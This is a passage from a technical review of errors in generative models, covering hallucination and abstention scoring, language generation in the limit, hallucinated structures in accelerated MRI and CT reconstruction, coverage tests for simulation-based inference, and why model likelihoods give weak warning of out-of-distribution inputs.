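which is above zero exactly when a is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula.) If the threshold is explicit, a model that knows how reliable its answers are can do well at every threshold.

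Penalizing wrong answers does not eliminate hallucinations, although Vempala (2025) presents it as a way to do so in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the best policy is still to give every answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and one in five of those answers will be wrong.

The scoring argument proves that guessing is the best way to pass these tests. It doesn't measure how strongly developers train for the tests, or how much of the remaining error comes from doing so. Accuracy figures can't settle this because they don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Separate error and abstention rates would show whether a model abstains when it should. Testing the theorems directly would also require the singleton share of the training data, but Das and Srivastava note that the training data of commercial models are rarely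 available.

A language model that can look facts up has less need to guess. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, because the model no longer has to store every fact in its network. A web search can also find facts that the training data lacked. If the search fails, the model must still either guess or abstain, and the usual grading still favours guessing.

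### Can errors ever stop?

A separate theory, called language generation in the limit, leaves out calibration and addresses whether a generator can eventually stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced it in 2024 as a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection of candidates. The opponent shows an algorithm the valid strings one at a time, and every valid string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't shown yet, but it never finds out whether its output was valid. The algorithm succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

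They proved that an algorithm can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked, except in very restricted collections.

An algorithm can generate valid examples of a language without determining exactly which language it is. Suppose the language contains either all positive whole numbers or all but one, and an opponent reveals its numbers one at a time. The algorithm can always produce the smallest number that neither it nor the opponent has mentioned. It makes at most one error, when it reaches the missing number. But if no number is missing, it can never rule out a missing number, because there are always numbers the opponent hasn't shown yet.

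### The price of breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines generation with breadth as a requirement that, after enough examples, the strings a model could produce are exactly the valid strings it hasn't seen. A model that rules out even one of these strings fails, so the requirement is far stricter than avoiding mode collapse in the usual sense.

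In the number game, the opponent can prevent breadth by holding back 7 while showing the other numbers. If the algorithm keeps 7 among its possible outputs forever, the opponent never shows it, so 7 is invalid and the error never goes away. If the algorithm rules 7 out, the opponent shows 7 and holds back another number. If this goes on forever, every number is valid, and the algorithm has ruled out valid numbers infinitely many times.

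Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same tradeoff exists for every countable collection in which the language can't be identified. Their theorem covers all models that write one token at a time, and it also holds when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. If breadth isn't required, the probability of failure can shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Allowing the model to miss finitely many valid strings doesn't make breadth easier to achieve, at least for models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

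Breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable collection if the data also include negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the number game, learning that 7 is invalid resolves the ambiguity. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback models get after pretraining could help in the same way.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that a weaker kind of breadth is possible without negative examples. They list the valid strings in a fixed order and measure the share of the first N that the algorithm ever produces, as N grows. The original 2024 algorithm can end up with a share of zero, because it keeps restricting itself to smaller sets of strings to avoid errors. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that always covers at least a fixed positive share and still makes only finitely many errors.

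They later raised this share to one half, which is the best possible guarantee because the algorithm gets no credit for repeating the opponent's strings. The smallest-number strategy already achieves one half in the number game, since the algorithm produces as many numbers as the opponent shows. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because density counts everything the algorithm produces over the endless game, while breadth concerns what it could produce at a single stage.

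If the algorithm must also name a candidate language at each turn and generate only from that language, coverage becomes unstable. Kleinberg and Wei show that the named languages can match the true language's density infinitely often, but in some games they must also become vanishingly sparse infinitely often.

### Errors that continue but become rare

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow an algorithm to keep making errors forever and ask on what fraction of turns it must make them. They show that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but there is one whose error rate falls to zero.

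In one example, languages are represented by an infinite tree in which every node has two branches. A node at depth d holds d strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. Once the opponent shows one string from a node, the other strings at that node are safe to use. The algorithm may make an error only when it runs out of safe strings at a node and has to guess the next branch, which happens at most once per node. The first 100 nodes on the path hold 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings, so the error rate at that point is at most 100/5,050, or about 2%. After 1,000 nodes, it is at most 0.2%.

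Other collections are harder. For every error rate above zero, up to and including 100%, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. They prove a similar result for error rate and coverage together, with coverage of up to one half. In the most extreme case, every infinite set of whole numbers is a candidate. The opponent always shows a number larger than any that either side has mentioned, so nothing the algorithm produces is valid.

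All of these collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include all their members. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, so the 2024 theorem still shows that errors can stop for them. But the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and it applies only if the algorithm is free to choose any valid string. A model asked for a particular person's birthday doesn't have that freedom. If the date is in neither the training data nor the search results, the model can only be sure of avoiding an error by saying it doesn't know.

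## Reconstructing what was not measured

A language model can answer "I don't know" when its data don't include a person's birthday, but a program that turns a shortened brain scan into a picture has to fill in every pixel, including details the scanner never measured. Reconstructing the picture is an inverse problem, which means recovering an original x from an incomplete or noisy measurement c. Other inverse problems include enlarging a small photograph and estimating how contagious a disease is from daily case counts.

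### Several originals for one measurement

Suppose a picture has two pixels and an instrument measures only their sum. If the sum is 10, the pixels could be 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the measurement unchanged. The changes an instrument can't detect make up its null space. An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, which describe everything from broad shapes to fine texture. A scan accelerated by a factor of four skips about three quarters of these frequencies, so many different images fit the remaining measurements.

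Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the originals:

p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) · p(x)

The factor p(c|x) describes the instrument and rules out originals that don't fit the measurement. If several originals fit equally well, their relative probabilities depend only on p(x), the distribution of originals in general. Even a perfect model of p(x|c) therefore fills in unmeasured details based on what other patients look like.

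Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, study the set of realistic originals that fit a measurement within its noise. If two of them are a distance d apart, any method that returns a single picture must be off by at least d/2 for one of them. For example, a healthy brain and a brain with a faint lesion might produce the same measurement. A method that always shows the lesion when it is there will then also show it in the healthy brain.

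They prove that if every reconstruction is realistic and fits its measurement, no false detail of this kind can be larger than the greatest distance between two originals that fit the same measurement. They also prove that methods whose reconstructions vary too little will add some small false details.

In medical imaging, "hallucination" means a false structure that a method adds or a real one that it removes. The resulting image can look like an ordinary brain scan, so it may lie well inside the support of the data. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows a fold added to a brain and a tear removed from knee cartilage. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that both errors become more likely as acceleration increases.

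### Realism against accuracy

If the T-shirt is equally likely to be teal (−1) or pink (1), answering grey (0) gives a squared error of 1 but is never right. Drawing −1 or 1 at random always gives a realistic answer, but half of the draws are wrong by 2, so the mean squared error is ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2.

Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that realism and accuracy conflict in this way for every measure of error, not only squared error. For squared error, *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) is the source of an exact formula, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

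D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here P is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of the outputs and that of the originals, and D(P) is the smallest error possible at that distance. The most accurate answer is the mean of p(x|c), which has error D* and distance P*. In the example both are 1, so perfect realism (P = 0) raises the error to 2. Answering −0.5 or 0.5 at random is a compromise, with P = 0.5 and an error of 1.25.

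A random draw from p(x|c) always has exactly twice the error of the mean, D*, because the original and the draw are two independent samples from the same distribution. Averaging N draws reduces the error to D* · (1 + 1/N), or 1.2 · D* for five draws, but makes the result less realistic. Perfect realism can be possible with an error below 2 · D*, because P compares all outputs with all originals, regardless of which measurement they belong to, and this is a weaker requirement than matching p(x|c).

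Choosing the most probable original has a different drawback, which is that a small change in the measurement can change the result sharply. In an example from Altekrüger and colleagues with two modes and a noisy measurement near the midpoint, the most probable value jumps from one mode to the other when the measurement changes from −0.01 to 0.01, even though the distribution p(x|c) barely changes.

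The choice between the mean image and a single draw could decide whether a patient's lesion appears. If a measurement leaves a 10% chance of a lesion, the mean image shows it at a tenth of its brightness, which is easy to overlook. A single draw shows a full lesion 10% of the time and no lesion otherwise. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) prove in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that a restoration method can't in general minimise distortion, perceptual difference from real images, and a classifier's error rate on the restored images all at once.

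### How training data added and removed tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI image (Flair) into another (T1). They used synthetic scans, half of them with tumours, and varied the share of tumours among the T1 training images across eleven levels from 0% to 100%. They trained a model at each level with each of three methods, for a total of 33 models.

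The most affected method was CycleGAN, an adversarial network that learns from unpaired images. Its discriminator compares translated images with real T1 images, and a second network has to recover the original Flair image from the translation. If the real T1 images contain no tumours, the generator can match them by removing tumours. The second network doesn't prevent this, because the translated image can contain hidden information that allows the tumours to be restored.

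The researchers translated 300 new images and used a classifier to look for tumours in the results. The classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's images as having a tumour as the share of tumour images in the T1 training data rose. An adversarial network trained on matched pairs kept the labels more stable. A network that only minimised pixel error did best, but it failed on tumours when its training data had none. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the trend is more reliable than any single label.

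Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature. The CycleGAN objective rewarded matching the T1 collection as a whole, even where this contradicted the patient's own image. The Flair images contain the tumours, so missing information can't be the main cause of the error.

### Radiologists' ratings of diffusion reconstructions

Many newer methods train a diffusion model on complete images and use the measurement only during sampling. The score of p(x|c) is the score of p(x), which the network supplies, plus a term that pulls the image towards agreement with the measurement. That term is known exactly only for clean images, so samplers approximate it at each step using the network's current estimate of the clean image. Because of this approximation, even a perfect network would not give exact draws from p(x|c).

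Arefeen, Levac and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI*, applied this to scans of newborns in intensive care. They discarded a third of the data (an acceleration of 1.5) and averaged five draws for each reconstruction. Two radiologists then compared 36 reconstructed slices with the full scans, knowing which was which. They saw nothing removed in 98.6% of scores and nothing added in 83.3%. They reported slight additions in 12.5% and clearer additions in 2.8%. Additions were therefore much more common than removals, even at this mild acceleration.

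In a blind comparison of whole scans, the average score for how clearly the brain stem appeared fell from 3.0 to 2.5 out of 3. Arefeen and colleagues consider the reconstructions adequate for clinical use because no structure scored below 2, but they label a score of 2 "limited".

*Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) reports a larger blind study of 80 patients, comparing standard scans, accelerated about twofold, with diffusion reconstructions from half as much data. One radiologist rated images from all 80 patients and preferred the reconstructions, giving them an average overall quality of 4.8 out of 5, against 4.5 for the standard scans. The other rated images from 21 patients and scored the reconstructions lower, at 4.0 against 4.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper calls the reconstructions non-inferior, but 21 patients are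 weak evidence of that, and agreement between the two radiologists was poor to fair. The study didn't test whether the images led to the same diagnoses.

In *Generative priors for MRI reconstruction trained from magnitude-only images using phase augmentation*, three clinicians rated diffusion-based reconstructions at an acceleration of 8.2 above those of an older method, but no reconstruction matched the full scan. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions may be invented or disappear at very high acceleration.

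Images can receive high quality ratings and still contain new errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method, in which 94.5% of cases had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% of the accelerated scans contained new artifacts. An artifact may not look like a lesion, so the 84.8% figure isn't a rate of false diagnoses.

### Errors that average scores miss

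Researchers usually compare a reconstruction with a full scan using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average squared error. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate that erasing a stroke lesion of 100 mm³, a cube less than 5 mm wide, changes this score by about 0.03 decibels, which corresponds to a rise of only 0.7% in the average squared error. At least 18 of the 263 studies they reviewed recorded both a score of this kind and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. The true number may be higher, because they counted only what titles, abstracts and indexing terms mentioned.

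The worse image can even get the better score. In one of Arefeen and colleagues' comparisons, the model with the lower pixel error produced more false structure in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles.

A more direct test is to insert artificial lesions and measure how well a program can still detect them. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) did this for networks that remove noise from low-dose CT scans. For lesions with a contrast of 160 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), detectability was lower after denoising in all 27 runs. False lesion-like signals did not clearly increase. A denoiser that receives only the noisy image can't add information about the patient, though it can make existing information easier for a person to see.

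Counting inserted lesions that disappear does not detect false lesions that appear elsewhere. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) therefore also searches reconstructions without inserted lesions for lesion-like blobs that the reference image lacks. The reference is itself a reconstruction, so a blob counted as false could still be real.

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding errors of any shape. The method divides each image into small patches and compares them with a reference at each spatial frequency. If the correlation drops below a threshold at too low a frequency, the patch is flagged as a possible hallucination. The table shows the results for four MRI images.

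| Method | Share of the data used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reconstruction | nearly all | 1.0% |
| Standard reconstruction | 50% | 11.2% |
| Standard reconstruction | 33% | 30.6% |
| Hand-designed smoothness rule | 33% | 21.4% |
| Neural network (U-Net) | 33% | 21.9% |

The neural network recovered some of what the standard reconstruction lost but was no better than the hand-designed rule. Its image had a high PSNR and looked about as good as the original, yet 43 of its 196 patches were flagged, compared with 42 for the rule. These counts are small, and the network was trained on scans of adults, whereas the test scans were of children.

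### A different scanner or a different patient

Both factors in Bayes' rule can change after training. A new scanner or noise level changes p(c|x), and a new group of patients changes p(x). A network trained on pairs of measurements and images learns both factors together. A diffusion model trained only on images learns just p(x), so p(c|x) can be changed without retraining. This let Arefeen and colleagues use the same network at accelerations of 1.5 and 2. Changing p(c|x) doesn't help if the patients differ from those in the training data.

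Suppose a measurement is three times as likely with a lesion as without one. If half of the training patients had lesions, a model that learned their distribution perfectly would include a lesion in 75% of its reconstructions from that measurement. It would do the same in a screening programme where 2% of people have lesions, although the correct figure there is about 6%. Many of its reconstructions would therefore show lesions that do not exist, even though the model made no error about its training data.

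Kc and colleagues tested a change in image processing on CT scans by training two adversarial networks to sharpen low-resolution images, one on smooth scans and the other on sharp scans. For the network trained on smooth scans, they flagged 3.7% of patches in smooth test images and 6.5% in sharp ones.

For the other network, the figures were 4.2% and 7.5%, even though its PSNR was better than the first network's. Elsewhere, the paper describes sharp images as unfamiliar to both networks. But if the second network did learn from sharp scans, the extra errors may occur because sharp images contain more fine detail to get wrong, and the mismatch with training may matter less than it seems.

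Altekrüger and colleagues bound the error at a single measurement, but their bound gives no useful guarantee for out-of-distribution conditions. They point to earlier experiments in which conditional normalizing flows became unstable on such inputs.

Requiring a reconstruction to agree with the measurement may help reduce false structures. In *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025), an adversarial network introduced false structures on a scan from a high-field machine, while a diffusion method that enforced agreement introduced no visible ones. Judging a few examples by eye can't rule out convincing false structures, so the paper also compares brain tissue volumes.

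A small amount of new data can help too. The stroke researchers trained a diffusion model on other types of MRI image, then fine-tuned it on 20 patients scanned with the target type. Its error was comparable to that of models trained with 344 such patients. Fine-tuning for too long increased the error again.

### Testing 90% regions on simulated cases

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into observations, such as an infection rate into daily case counts, and want to infer the parameters from the observations. In simulation-based inference, they train a conditional model on simulated pairs of parameters and observations. Given an observation, the model outputs a distribution over the parameters. From this distribution they can report a 90% region, the smallest set of parameter values that has a total probability of 90% under the model.

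The simulator also provides a test of these regions:

1. Draw an infection rate from the distribution assumed before seeing any data.
2. Simulate case counts with that rate.
3. Give the counts to the model and compute its 90% region.
4. Check whether the region contains the rate from step 1.

A perfect model's 90% regions contain the true rate 90% of the time, or in about 900 of 1,000 trials, give or take 19. If the true distribution is Gaussian and the model's version has the right centre but only 60% of the right spread, its 90% regions contain the true rate only 68% of the time.

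A related test needs only samples. It draws 99 values from the model and counts how many are below the true value. For a perfect model, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. An overconfident model produces too many counts near 0 and 99, because the true value often lies outside its narrow range.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues applied the coverage test to the leading methods in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (2021). Every method gave overconfident regions on at least one problem, and even a large number of simulations didn't guarantee wide enough regions. Combining five models consistently gave higher coverage than the average single model. The mixture is wider if the models are each too narrow but centred on different values, but combining them doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

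*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) accepts that the learned distributions will never be perfect and aims to avoid overconfidence. A region that is too wide leaves a hypothesis open for longer, but one that is too narrow can wrongly exclude the truth. The 2021 benchmark doesn't cover methods based on diffusion-style scores, which entered the field later.

A model can pass the test and still be unreliable. One that ignores the observation and always returns the distribution from step 1 will pass, although it has learned nothing from the data. Errors can also cancel, for example if 90% regions contain the truth 80% of the time for half of the observations and 100% of the time for the rest. And because all the test cases come from the simulator, the test can't detect differences between the simulator and the real world.

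### What the safeguards can reveal

Comparing a reconstruction with its measurement exposes only errors that would change the measurement. If two pixels must add up to 10, a reconstruction of 3 and 4 fails the check, but 3 and 7 passes even if the true values are 7 and 3. Mai and colleagues stress that this kind of check can't detect invented structure in the null space.

Iagaru and colleagues instead estimate how much the measurement leaves undetermined. Their algorithms search for realistic originals that fit the same measurement and calculate how far apart those originals are. This doesn't require the patient's true image, and the estimate converges to the correct value under suitable sampling assumptions. However, the method needs a good collection of originals, because the estimate can't account for a rare kind of lesion that is missing from the collection.

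Showing several reconstructions can reveal ambiguity that a single image hides, provided the model represents that ambiguity. Even when five reconstructions are drawn independently from the correct distribution, a lesion with a probability of 10% is absent from all of them 59% of the time. Varied reconstructions can also occur in the wrong proportions. *Multi-modal Generative Adversarial Networks Make Realistic and Diverse but Untrustworthy Predictions* (Hyatt and Lee, 2021) found that the networks' outputs were realistic and diverse but didn't follow the correct distribution.

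Reconstructions can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Personalized MR-Informed Diffusion Models for 3D PET Image Reconstruction*, diffusion-based methods had low variance but high bias, so their results were consistent but systematically off. Conventional methods had less bias but more variance.

A map of uncertain regions condenses many draws into one image by showing how much each pixel varies. In an example from Arefeen and colleagues, the variation was larger where the reconstruction error was larger. The map misses whatever the draws miss, and it doesn't show how pixels vary together. A lesion of brightness 1 that appears in 10% of draws gives its pixels a standard deviation of 0.3, and so does harmless noise of that size. A radiologist would need to see the draws to tell the two apart.

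Further measurements can answer questions that these checks cannot. In the Deep Resolve Boost study, two patients' accelerated scans had new spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

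## Why a model's own probabilities give weak warning

Further measurements take time and money and are often impossible. A model that supplies a likelihood seems to offer an easier check. If q(x|c) is close to p(x|c), an x that doesn't belong should get a low value, so a program could reject anything below a threshold. This might catch both an out-of-distribution output, such as an image that resembles no photograph, and a good picture of a cat labelled "bird". In 1994, Bishop proposed using density models this way.

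### House numbers above animals

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the density it assigned to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per colour value, and CIFAR10's own test images averaged 3.46. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the unfamiliar images scored higher, by an average of about 3,300 bits per image. Similarly, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than unseen pictures of clothing.

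The whole range of SVHN values was shifted upwards, so a few odd images can't explain this. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into noisy codes, behaved the same way. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. But a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR10 images a higher density than SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the problem came from the term that corrects a flow's density for how the flow stretches space, because this term gave the house-number images their higher density. But flows that apply the same correction to every image had the same problem.

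### High density without familiarity

In many dimensions, a model can assign the highest density to points it almost never generates. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR10 image has colour values, has a density at zero e¹⁵³⁶ times as high as at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about √3072, or 55, from zero, because the region near zero has almost no volume. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this as the explanation for the high densities that models assign to unfamiliar images of house numbers. They call the region where samples fall the typical set.

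Under the same Gaussian, unfamiliar data with the same mean as the training data get higher densities on average if they vary less. If their variance is V in each coordinate, their average log density exceeds that of the training data by (1 − V)/2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per coordinate. For V = 0.25 this is 0.375, or 1,152 nats in total. For V = 4 it is −1.5, so these data would be easy to detect. Detection therefore works in only one direction, as it did with the house numbers.

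A general formula, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work on entropy, separates the causes. If r is the distribution of the unfamiliar data, then

average log q over p − average log q over r = KL(r‖q) − KL(p‖q) + H(r) − H(p)

where H is entropy. Detection needs the left side to be positive. In the Gaussian example with V = 0.25, KL(r‖q) is 0.318 per coordinate and the entropy difference is −0.693, which gives −0.375. The model is perfect here, so KL(p‖q) is already zero and better training can't help. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the unfamiliar data that get high likelihoods as "simpler" than the training data.

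A perfect model of photographs might not fail. If CIFAR10 could never contain a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density and detect all of them. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a 2021 analysis that attributes the failure to errors in the learned density instead. These errors and the low entropy of house numbers could both contribute. A network may give house numbers some density when it should give them none, and their low entropy then raises their density above that of the training data.

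Several papers propose causes for such errors. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to the single Gaussian that supplies the noise in many models. Replacing it with a mixture lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images on two pairs of datasets. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites a different explanation, that flows prioritize pixel statistics over the meaning of the image.

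Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the sides of some squares are spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm, so every side length has the same density. If we describe the same squares by area, the density is 0.5 at 1 cm² and 0.25 at 4 cm², so the smallest squares now seem twice as typical as the largest.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the likelihood of x is only half of what is needed to detect unfamiliar data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on its density among unfamiliar data divided by its density among familiar data. This ratio is the same in any coordinates, but a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector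 if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly, because the numerator is then constant. This assumption fits images poorly, since uniformly random pixels look like static and few unfamiliar images do.

A better model can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar values. In an example from the 2025 critique, familiar and unfamiliar values follow Gaussian distributions with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If one value is drawn at random from each group, a perfect model of the familiar values gives the familiar one the higher density in 86% of pairs. A terrible model, with its mean far below zero, gives the higher density to the smaller value, which is the familiar one in 92% of pairs.

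### Corrections, and data on which likelihood works

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on ten pairs of image datasets, five of which are shown in the table. Each number is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The complexity correction accounts for how much an ordinary image compressor shrinks the file. The typicality test rejects both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. The likelihood ratio compares the model's likelihood with a second model's.

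| Familiar data, unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, house numbers | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| House numbers, CIFAR10 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR10, celebrity faces | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Celebrity faces, CIFAR10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

Every correction helps greatly with the best-known failure but does worse than guessing on another pair. Choosing a correction therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar data will look like.

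Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, and adds more if the image looks less like the training data to a separate pretrained network. It scored at least 0.92 on all ten pairs. But the pretrained network's similarity score alone, without the flow, did slightly better on five pairs, equally well on four and slightly worse on one. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat it. Their method also worked equally well when they removed the image and gave the flow only the noise. In another test, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to the house numbers let a flow trained on CIFAR10 detect nearly all of them. That is two or three of the 256 brightness levels, so the likelihood depends far more on fine noise than on what the image shows.

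Testing many images together is easier than testing one. A single image at 2.4 bits per value could be an unusually plain CIFAR10 photograph, but a hundred such images would be very unlikely to come from CIFAR10. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore tests batches. A batch test can reveal that a camera has changed, but it doesn't help someone who has only one doubtful image.

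Likelihood works much better on ordinary tables of data. Kim and colleagues compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 such datasets, and the flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86 against 0.84 for the next best. They credit the smaller number of columns, usually under 100, and the weaker correlations between them. They also report that the image paradox rarely occurs in tables, but their criterion is lenient. They count a failure only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and every one of those wins exceeds a set margin. On one dataset, the flow did worse than guessing and seven detectors beat it, but one of them won by only 0.0002, so this didn't count as a failure. The average scores don't depend on this criterion.

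Unfamiliar images are easier to detect if the density model receives features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR10 pixels still gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, but one trained on features did much better. On a benchmark with ImageNet as the familiar data, the average AUROC was 0.93 with features from one network and 0.64 with those from another. A simple nearest-neighbour comparison got 0.93 and 0.67 from the same features, so the choice of features mattered far more than the use of likelihood.

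### Blending two real images

Fetaya and colleagues hoped that the probabilities of class-conditional models would give a stronger warning. To classify well, such a model has to separate the classes, so it should assign low density to the region between them. They tested this with the more accurate flows described earlier.

One experiment blended pairs of real images from different classes as α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀, with 100 values of α between 0 and 1. Both originals had to be correctly classified and pass a likelihood threshold. Among 1,487 pairs of digits, only 0.5% had every blend pass the threshold too. On CIFAR10, every blend from all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold accepted only 78.6% of real test images. On average, the model assigned the CIFAR10 blends slightly higher likelihoods than the originals.

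Entropy probably explains part of this. Averaging two unrelated photographs with equal contrast reduces the contrast to about 71% of its original level, and smoother images tend to get higher likelihoods. But averaging two MNIST digits produces grey strokes, which are easy to tell from the dataset's mostly black and white pixels.

Blends can also be used to attack a classifier. A boundary attack starts with a real image of the wrong class and moves it towards the image under attack while the classifier still gives the wrong class. When the altered image also had to stay above the likelihood threshold, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR10 and never on MNIST. An attack that follows the model's gradients evaded detection in 14% to 17% of cases on MNIST but only 3% to 6% on CIFAR10, so a detector that resists one attack may still fail against another.

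CIFAR10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a control. They kept the MNIST digits but replaced the black background of each with a greyscale CIFAR10 photograph, blurred to varying degrees.

| Images | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on black | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
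| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model no longer assigned low likelihood to blends between images, just as on CIFAR10. The cause seems to be the large amount of detail in the background, which the label doesn't help predict. It can't be poor classification, because the model still recognised the digits almost perfectly.

### Why a wrong label goes unnoticed

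The same detail hides mismatches between an image and its condition. For a model to give the correct label a probability of at least 1 − δ among C equally common labels, it is enough if the log-likelihood under that label exceeds the log-likelihood under each other label by

ln C + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

With ten labels and δ = 0.00001, this gap is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats. (The paper gives about 6, which is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) At 3.54 bits per value, the negative log-likelihood of a CIFAR10 image is about 7,500 nats. So even when a model assigns 99.999% probability to the label "cat", switching the label to "bird" changes the image's log-likelihood by less than 0.2%.

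A gap of 13.8 nats is only 0.0065 bits per value, and real images differ from each other by much more. About a fifth of the real test images exceeded the blending experiment's threshold of 4 bits per value, which is 0.46 bits above the average. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of the test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one, and the difference was much smaller than the variation between images.

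This is the log C argument from training, applied to detection. Comparing the likelihoods of one image under different labels still works, because the background contributes about the same to each. But the comparison requires a list of possible conditions, which a free-form prompt doesn't provide.

### A nearly perfect model that can still be fooled

Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which these problems persist even when the model is almost perfect. It has two equally common classes of points in 200 dimensions, spread evenly within each region of the table below.

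| Distance from the centre | Class 0 in the data | Class 0 in the model | Class 1 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (ball) | 0.1% | 0.0000005% | 0.001% |
| 1 to 1.1 (shell) | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0% |
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 99.999% |

The model fits class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the points evenly over the ball and the shell. Volume grows with the 200th power of the radius, so the two regions together have 1.1²⁰⁰ (about 190 million) times the volume of the ball. The model therefore puts about one in 190 million class 0 points in the ball, although the data have one in 1,000 there.

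This error hardly affects the divergence. Since class 0 makes up half of the data,

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ · [0.001 · ln(0.001 · 1.9 × 10⁸) + 0.999 · ln 0.999] ≈ 0.0056 nats

The divergence in the other direction is about 0.0005 nats. An ordinary accuracy test would also show almost nothing, because only 0.05% of the data lie in the ball.

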